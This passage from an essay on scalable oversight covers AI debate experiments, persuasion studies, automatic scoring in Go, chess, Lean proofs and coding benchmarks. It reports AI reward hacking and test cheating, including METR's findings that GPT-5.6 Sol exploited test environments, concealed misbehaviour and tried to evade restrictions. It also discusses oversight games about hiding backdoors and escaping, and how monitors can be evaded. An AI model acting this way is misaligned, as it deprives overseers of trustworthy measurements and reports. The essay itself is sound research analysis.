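Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win under certain assumptions. She must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and her argument must be stable, meaning that if each of its claims has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a limit set in advance. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. Someone would have to overturn a quarter of the 400 to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten claims that must all be true has a ρ of 10, because a 10 percent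 chance of error in each can be enough to overturn the conclusion. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. At a depth of 3, this is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10.

To defeat a dishonest Alice, Bob needs computing power comparable to hers, but he does not need stability. The proof's upper limit on the computing power he needs grows very quickly with the number of claims per round, however, and going from two claims to ten raises it about 84 million times. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper had an error, which three of its authors found and corrected by changing the definition of stability.

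The protocol is safer than ordinary debate because it rejects unstable arguments, but some of the arguments it rejects are true. This may be a good trade, but it does not help with the doctor's rash. A system that knows something only through long experience, and can't break it into many separate pieces of evidence that people can judge, will earn no reward for being right. The theorem also assumes that people's answers in the last round are correct. If everyone believes that a program's delays can't reveal a password, the debate will reach the same wrong conclusion.

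### A missing text, skill or concept

Most early experiments tested judges who lacked information that the debaters had. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a passage that the judge couldn't read. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that this advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage, which suggests that debate helped partly by letting debaters quote it. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. The benefits were smaller, and debate did not consistently beat having judges answer the questions themselves.

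A missing passage is easy to supply, but a judge who lacks a skill or a concept may be unable to work out the answer even with every relevant fact.

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps a judge that is less skilled than the model it judges. A strong model answered programming problems or puzzles made of colored grids, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the answer was right. In one pair, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 percent of the puzzles and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5 percent. Judges were scored from 0 to 100, with equal weight on recognizing right and wrong answers. Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models, though one of these gains fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. It made no measurable difference for the other two pairs. Where debate helped,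 it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. Cutting the debate to a single critique made no measurable difference.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections rather than test them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. It may also explain why a missing concept is harder to deal with than a missing skill. A critic that knows about the fungus is better informed than the raters, but they may be unable to check its objection.

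In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested human judges on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. They chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Judges picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Accuracy did not really change among judges who questioned a single model instead, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

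The diamond agent's update formula gives a rough estimate of how this improvement would affect training. Suppose a system gives true and false answers equally often and gets a reward of 1 whenever the judge accepts its answer. With a perfect judge, the push toward true answers is 0.25. With the judges' first choices, it would be 0.5 × (0.413 − 0.5) ≈ −0.04, so training would favor false answers. After the debate, it would be 0.5 × (0.576 − 0.5) ≈ +0.04. On average, the debates changed reversed feedback into weakly discriminating feedback, though the judges may still have favored the false answer on some questions.

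Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. Panels of AI judges were not significantly more accurate after the debate than before it. When the judges on a panel were all alike, a minority gave up its answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

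### Training on the verdict

In these experiments the debaters were following instructions. Training them to win rewards them for finding the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself and did not change during training. It voted eight times on each answer, and each debater's reward was its share of the votes, so a six-to-two split gave one debater 0.75 and the other 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

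When Alice trained without a critic, her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell, as Gao and colleagues had found with reward models. The judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the correct answers. With Bob's critiques, the verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and Alice kept her peak accuracy for much longer. Her peak was slightly higher, at 74.7 percent, up from 72.6 percent without a critic. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. Preventing the later fall in accuracy probably matters more than raising the peak by two points, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

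Debate worked this well only after Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward length. Kenton and colleagues think that training debaters will probably lead them to exploit the judge by default. They also report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, critics won with spurious objections even as the accuracy of the answers rose. But word limits may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake, especially when the judge needs to learn something new to understand the objection.

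*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows in a formal model that a slightly unreliable judge can make learning through debate disproportionately less accurate. Having the AIs compete can also work less well than having them cooperate, an approach few researchers have tried.

### Wider gaps

How much debate helps may also depend on how far the system is ahead of its judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models of many different strengths play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight. They measured the models' general ability by Chatbot Arena Elo ratings and fitted curves relating it to skill at each game. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the stronger side were 400 points ahead, a gap at which a chess player would be expected to score about 10 points in 11 games against the weaker player.

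| Game | What the stronger side tries to do | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade the judge of the answer it has to defend | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hide its role from players who want to vote it out | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Gain trust and escape in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other three games, but a judge who flipped a coin would be right 50 percent of the time. The estimates for all four games generally fall as the gap grows, and those for debate approach 50 percent. More encouragingly, on most of the question sets, stronger judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge.

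These estimates already allow for supervision in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so smaller steps help only if each is much more likely to work than a single large one. If the large step would work 40 percent of the time, two smaller steps that each work 70 percent of the time are better, since both would succeed 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7), but two that each work 60 percent of the time are worse, at 36 percent. Engels and colleagues calculated the results of these chains from their curves and did not run them, and their models were only playing the part of an AI that resists oversight.

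### Can a judge resist persuasion?

Debaters win by persuading the judge, so it matters whether the truth persuades people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations, most of them about British policy. The AI systems moved people's opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, while elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

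The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. An AI restricted to messages of human length and speed made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and listeners had almost no sense of when they were hearing false ones. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and listeners' impression that the persuader had made things up was 0.05.

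This is evidence against relying on a judge who hears from one model, but it is weaker evidence against debate. Nobody argued the other side, and most of the conversations were about opinions rather than questions with a right answer. The listeners were not trying to catch mistakes, and a paid judge with time to look things up would probably catch more. The AI systems' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

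In a debate, an equally capable opponent can point out a false claim. But an opponent who has to answer many claims may not get to the important one, so limits on length seem useful. A judge who is bad at recognizing false claims may also be no better at recognizing false objections.

### Teaching the judge

A judge could instead learn the concept they lack, which might take a minute for the password checker but hundreds of cases for the doctor's rash.

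Carro and colleagues tested whether judges had learned about the topic, and not just which side had won, by asking them a different question about the same topic after some of the debates. Their accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant. Each debater had at most 300 words, which is very little for teaching anyone a new subject. None of these experiments tried to teach judges a concept that only the system had.

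Teaching raters a single important concept and collecting their judgments could take a reasonable amount of time. Suppose ten raters need 20 hours each to learn the concept, and then together make 2,000 comparisons at ten minutes each. That is 200 hours of teaching and about 333 hours of rating. A thousand concepts would take more than half a million hours, or about 270 people working full-time for a year. The system might form new concepts faster than this, and some of them might make sense only to people who had already learned others. Developers would therefore have to choose which concepts to teach. Debates could help them choose, because a step that judges repeatedly fail to follow may depend on a concept they need to learn.

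The more serious difficulty is that the system itself may have to teach judges the new concept. In the persuasion study, people felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, so a judge's feeling of understanding is not good evidence that they understand. A better test is whether the concept helps the judge make predictions that the system can't influence. The orchard's raters could learn to recognize the fungus, examine the roots of trees they had never seen, and predict which would be healthy the next year. If they did better than raters without the lesson, the concept would correspond to something real, though they would still have to decide how much it mattered. The test can't be completed until the effects appear, which may take ten years. Chess grandmasters have learned concepts from a chess program much more easily, since they were already experts and could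 try out each new idea in a game.

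## Scores from rules and tests: games, proofs and code

A chess player can test a strange new idea by playing it, because the rules of chess determine who wins. Developers can likewise train AI systems on scores from the rules of a game, an automatic proof checker, or a set of tests for a program. Nobody has to judge the system's reasoning, so it may not matter that people lack the system's concepts, as long as they could write the rules, checker or tests without them.

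### A move that looked like a mistake

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. According to the web page *Game 2 · Move 37*, players traditionally claimed territory on the third and fourth lines, and thought the fifth was too high for claiming territory and too low for building influence. Michael Redmond, a professional player commentating on the game, thought the move was a mistake. Google Arts & Culture reports that AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose it. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

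One win is weak evidence that a move was good, since AlphaGo might have won without it. Training provided a much better test. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo first learned from thousands of expert games, then played different versions of itself and learned from its mistakes. Suppose an unusual move raises the chance of winning from 50 to 52 percent. Nobody could detect this in a few games, but after about 5,000 games with each move, the difference would be twice its standard error, the usual measure of random variation. The results would favor the better move even if no one could explain why.

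AlphaGo also contained a value network, which predicts who will win. It does much the same job as a reward model, but the results of games can correct its predictions.

Now suppose that experts had trained AlphaGo by rating each move as it was played, and that they gave a conventional move 0.8 and the unusual one 0.3. If the program chose between them equally often, the update formula for the diamond agent would give a push toward the unusual move of

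0.25 × (0.3 − 0.8) = −0.125.

With the results of games as the score, the push would be

0.25 × (0.52 − 0.50) = 0.005.

Game results give a much weaker training signal than expert ratings, but the signal favors moves that help win, and the program can play as many games as it needs. The ratings would have taught AlphaGo to play moves that experts respect. That might have made it a very strong player, since experts know a lot about Go, but it would have learned to avoid moves like the 37th.

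Some experts might have rated the move well. Lee said that one of AlphaGo's moves had convinced him the program was creative. Raters could also have waited to see how the game developed, but this would not always have helped. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) describes an early move in the fifth game that looked like a mistake but might have been a good new idea, and says commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead until close to the end.

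Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* quotes one of AlphaGo's creators as saying that the team had no idea what moves it would come up with, and that its moves were much better than the team's own. This did not make the score any less reliable, because the player who controlled more of the board still won, however AlphaGo represented the position. De Blanc had rejected goals defined on an agent's inputs because builders care about the world behind the inputs, but winning at Go depends on nothing beyond the board.

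A score based only on who wins leaves out everything else a person might want from a game. A program that wins by one point scores the same as one that wins by fifty, and it earns nothing extra for making the game enjoyable for a beginner.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero, a later program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that people did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

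They represented a concept as a direction in the list of numbers that makes up one layer of the network. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines it had considered, and looked for the vector v that solves

minimize ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's internal state at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its state at the same step of a worse line. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, so keeping it small favors vectors with few nonzero entries. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the worse one. If a plan aims to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

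This produced many candidates, some familiar and some useful in only one position. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in the relevant positions. They trained that version on examples and checked whether it then found AlphaZero's moves in new positions. This step removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. They then compared the remaining concepts with the network's internal states in human games and in AlphaZero's own games, and dropped 27.1 percent of them because they could be explained too well by the human games. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would have passed both tests.

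One surviving concept involved a bishop move that provokes the opponent into advancing a pawn. The bishop then retreats, which seems to waste a move, but the advanced pawn is a weakness that can make a later queen sacrifice work.

Each grandmaster first attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report the scores as percentages, and multiplying these by the number of puzzles at each stage gives the number of correct answers.

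| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging if we hope that people can learn a system's concepts, but the sample is very small, and one player gained only one puzzle. All four took the lesson, so there is no untaught player to compare them with, and the puzzles varied in difficulty. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles and then chose a different one.

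The first column also gives a rough idea of what human feedback would have taught AlphaZero. If developers had trained it to copy these grandmasters, it would have learned a different move in three quarters of the positions. The positions were unusually hard, though, and recognizing a good move is easier than finding one. When the grandmasters saw AlphaZero's solutions, they called some clever and others unnatural, but they often appreciated the plan.

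Agreement with AlphaZero is a reasonable standard for a chess lesson because the program has proved its strength by winning. As Schut and colleagues point out, truth is much easier to establish in chess than at the frontiers of science or medicine. If a system taught raters a new concept of human well-being and they then agreed with its judgments more often, there would be no test like winning games to show whether they had learned something true.

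### How a program can check a proof

Mathematicians usually write proofs for each other and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. In a formal proof, the author writes every step in a language with fixed rules, and a program checks that each step follows those rules. Lean is a language for such proofs and a program that checks them.

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it equals 2k for some whole number k. If a = 2m and b = 2n, then

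a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).

A program checks this proof by confirming that the first step replaces a and b with equal expressions, that the second is a permitted rearrangement, and that the result has the form the definition requires. If the author had written 2(m + n + 1), the program would have rejected the second step. The check requires no information about why someone would care about even numbers or how the author thought of the proof.

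Such a checker also works for proofs that use new concepts. Suppose a system invents a kind of object that no mathematician has thought of, and uses it to prove an old conjecture about whole numbers. It has to define the object in terms that Lean already accepts, so Lean can always check a step by using the definition. The mathematicians who posed the conjecture only have to recognize it in the statement that Lean checked, even if they don't understand the new concept or find it natural.

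A proof checker can also, in principle, handle proofs of any length. It examines every step and rejects the proof if even a single step out of a million is bad. In the debates that Barnes and Christiano studied, by contrast, a small doubt about each of 30 steps left the judge unsure of the conclusion.

Developers can use such a checker to train a system by scoring valid proofs 1 and invalid proofs 0. In a Lean Community (2025) discussion, one participant compared this kind of training with AlphaZero's. If a problem is so hard that every attempt fails, all the attempts score 0 and the system can't learn from the scores. It would have to work up to such problems through easier ones.

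The checker also doesn't test whether the formal statement matches what people meant to prove. Suppose someone wants a theorem about all even numbers but accidentally writes "every number that is both even and odd." No such number exists, so Lean would accept a proof that all of them are greater than a billion. A person has to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* notes that mathematicians still have to assess the assumptions and significance of a formally verified result.

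### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI has published mathematics both with and without formal proofs. Every result in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, came with a Lean proof. On October 6, OpenAI announced a far larger release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and about 42 percent of the main results had a formal proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports.

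The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong plus or minus sign. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

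Any mathematician would understand a sign error, but a reader can easily miss one in a long manuscript full of unfamiliar ideas. A formal check of the same argument would have caught the error. OpenAI had a similar experience in February 2026, when it attempted ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts' feedback supported at least five of the attempts, but that OpenAI had been confident in another that turned out to be wrong.

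By late November, mathematicians had checked only some of the October manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most to be correct or repairable, according to Infobae, but thought some of the proofs without a formal check would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, Infobae reports, and he expected mathematicians to take time to accept the results.

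People can be wrong about what a formal proof establishes. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, so the result probably still holds. But anyone who took the Lean proof as confirmation of the paper's argument would have been mistaken.

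Mathematicians' reactions also suggest what a model might learn if it were rewarded according to their opinions. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the manuscripts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Suppose a rater gives 0.2 to a clumsy but valid proof and 0.7 to an elegant one with a hidden sign error. Training on these scores would favor the flawed proof. A formal checker would give the valid proof 1 and the flawed one 0.

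But the checker would give that clumsy proof the same score as a clear one. A model trained only on such a score would not be rewarded for explaining itself, choosing an interesting question or crediting earlier work. The August results show that this matters to mathematicians. All ten had formal proofs, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used existing ideas without properly citing them. The checker reliably tests validity, but people have to judge the rest of what they want from mathematics.

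### When the test is wrong

Programmers can sometimes prove that a program does exactly what they specified, but more often they run it on a few cases and see whether it gives the expected results. These tests approximate what the programmers want, and can leave out something important, as with the password checker whose delays gave away the password, or require something that nobody needs.

In 2026, OpenAI examined two widely used benchmarks of how well models program, whose problems come from real software projects. The model gets a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code. It passes if the changed program passes tests that the model hasn't seen.

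The first benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, was an attempt to remove bad problems from an older one. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, or about 82 problems.

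In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests required the solution to be written in one specific way. One set of tests, for example, required a function called "get_annotation," a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

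The models had also seen some of the problems and solutions during training. Every model OpenAI tested could reproduce details of certain problems or the original programmers' fixes. This helped them on problems with flawed tests, because a model that remembered the original fix might know which function name the tests required. Such a model can score higher than one that works out a correct solution but uses a different name.

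OpenAI recommended that developers use another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and concluded that 249 were broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks were unsound and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a comment by someone who had independently audited the whole benchmark, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 percent.

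The flaws have different effects on the score.

| Flaw in the task | First program | Second program | Which scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests require details that the description omits | Fixes the bug in another way | Does not fix the bug | Neither, because both fail |
| The tests check only part of the feature | Adds the whole feature | Adds the part that the tests check | Neither, because both pass |
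| The description contradicts the tests | Does what the description asks | Does what the tests require | The second |

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The top-scoring model passed about 587 tasks. By OpenAI's lower count, only 531 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It may have passed some of those with incomplete work.

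The audits show how hard it is to write good tests, since experts had already reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers had the concepts they needed, such as that a function can have more than one name, and they found the flaws once they looked closely enough. OpenAI notes that AI systems now make this kind of inspection much easier, which supports the hope that people can repair feedback as systems improve. However, these benchmarks measure finished models, and the audits don't show how many of the tests that developers use in training have similar flaws.

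For some other evaluations, OpenAI has stopped relying on automatic tests. In GDPVal, experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the whole solution. Reviewers can accept a good program that a strict test would reject. But they can also overlook what they don't understand, a problem automatic scores were supposed to avoid.

### When passing is not solving

A model can also pass a sound test without doing the task. In June 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 programming tasks to estimate the model's 50 percent time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

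METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR (2026) therefore calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted attempts that involved cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) |
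| Not at all | 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same model and the same attempts. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measure of what the model can do. Leaving out the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so it is not a neutral choice. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest estimate would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

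The same choice in training would decide what the model learns. Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds 40 percent of the time and a cheating attempt passes the tests 90 percent of the time. If every pass scores 1, training favors cheating. If a monitor catches a share q of the cheating attempts that pass, and those score 0, cheating earns 0.9 × (1 − q) on average. Honest work then earns more only if

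0.9 × (1 − q) < 0.4, so q > 56 percent.

On a task that the model can solve honestly only 5 percent of the time, the monitor would have to catch more than 94 percent of cheating attempts. The monitor therefore has to work best on the hardest tasks, where people are also least likely to understand what the model did. Developers could instead make the penalty for being caught larger than the reward for success. The monitor could then catch a smaller share of the cheating, but it would still have to detect some.

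Penalizing what a monitor catches also favors whatever it misses. If only half of a model's tricks are easy to detect, training with the monitor may remove those and leave the rest. METR, which worries about this, was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because that suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might be more concerned if a future model seemed much better behaved, since that model could have learned to avoid detection.

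METR also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If developers penalized suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to hide it. Developers who leave the reasoning out of the score can still use it to check whether the score is working.

METR does not say what in training caused the cheating, and thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often it occurs. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model concealed misbehavior or tried to get around restrictions. Finding both kinds of behavior in one model doesn't show that either led to the other, though rewarding a model for exploiting flawed tests might make it misbehave more generally.

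METR's usual rule also depends on human judgment, unlike the score in Go. To decide whether an attempt is cheating, someone has to know what the task was for and recognize that the model did something else. Programmers can do this by reading carefully, as long as the model's tricks involve things they understand. If a trick depended on a concept they lacked, they might count it as a success, just as the vault's owners might see a perfect picture of the missing diamond and believe it was still there.

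### Is the outcome good for people?

The scoring rule in Go defines winning, so a program can earn the score for a win in training only by winning. A formal checker determines whether a proof is valid, but people have to choose the statement to be proved. Tests for a program cover only some of what its users want, and a program that runs on the same computer as its tests may be able to interfere with them. Nobody knows how to write a rule that determines whether an outcome is good for people, and tests for this would have the same weaknesses as tests for programs.

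Some of what people want is easy to score, though. Doctors can count how many patients are alive five years after a treatment. A system trained on this count could choose treatments using concepts that no doctor has, much as AlphaGo chose its move on the fifth line. The feedback would still favor treatments that keep people alive. This is a serious point in favor of the gradualist reply, because survival matters a great deal and raters can record it without understanding biology.

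Scoring treatments only by survival goes wrong when other things matter too. Suppose one treatment keeps 90 percent of patients alive and another keeps 91 percent alive but leaves them all in severe pain. The second gets the higher score. Doctors can add pain to the score, because they know about it and can ask patients how they feel. They would then have to decide how much survival to give up for how much relief, and they couldn't decide that from medical knowledge alone. And if a treatment damaged something that mattered to patients but that nobody had thought to measure, the new score would leave it out too.

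A longer list of measurements would help, but people would have to write it using the concepts they already have. A town might score the system that runs its waterworks by testing the water for twelve harmful chemicals. If the system discovers that a thirteenth is harmful, removing it does not raise the system's score. If the town also rewards low costs, the system scores higher by leaving the chemical in.

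The town could also wait and see whether people fell ill. This is closer to how AlphaGo learned, since it scores the outcome instead of the means. But the town can't undo thirty years of drinking the water the way a program can replay a lost game. AlphaGo could also compare the results of thousands of games, while there may be only one town, where much else is changing at the same time. Someone would still have to decide which changes in people's health, habits or character counted as harm.

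A formal proof does not avoid this problem either. A system might prove that its plan will keep every listed chemical below a certain limit. A valid proof shows only that this follows from the assumptions about how the waterworks operates. The water could still be unsafe if those assumptions are false or the list omits a harmful chemical. The programmer who writes the list is in the same position as de Blanc's programmer, who could state a goal only in an ontology they understood.

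Automatic scores may therefore widen the gap that the gradualist reply is supposed to close. A system can practice games, proofs and programming far beyond human ability, because the score still works when people no longer understand what the system is doing. It may form many new concepts and become much better at planning. But its training on how to treat people still depends on raters, or on tests that people wrote, and those don't improve just because the system has learned more mathematics.
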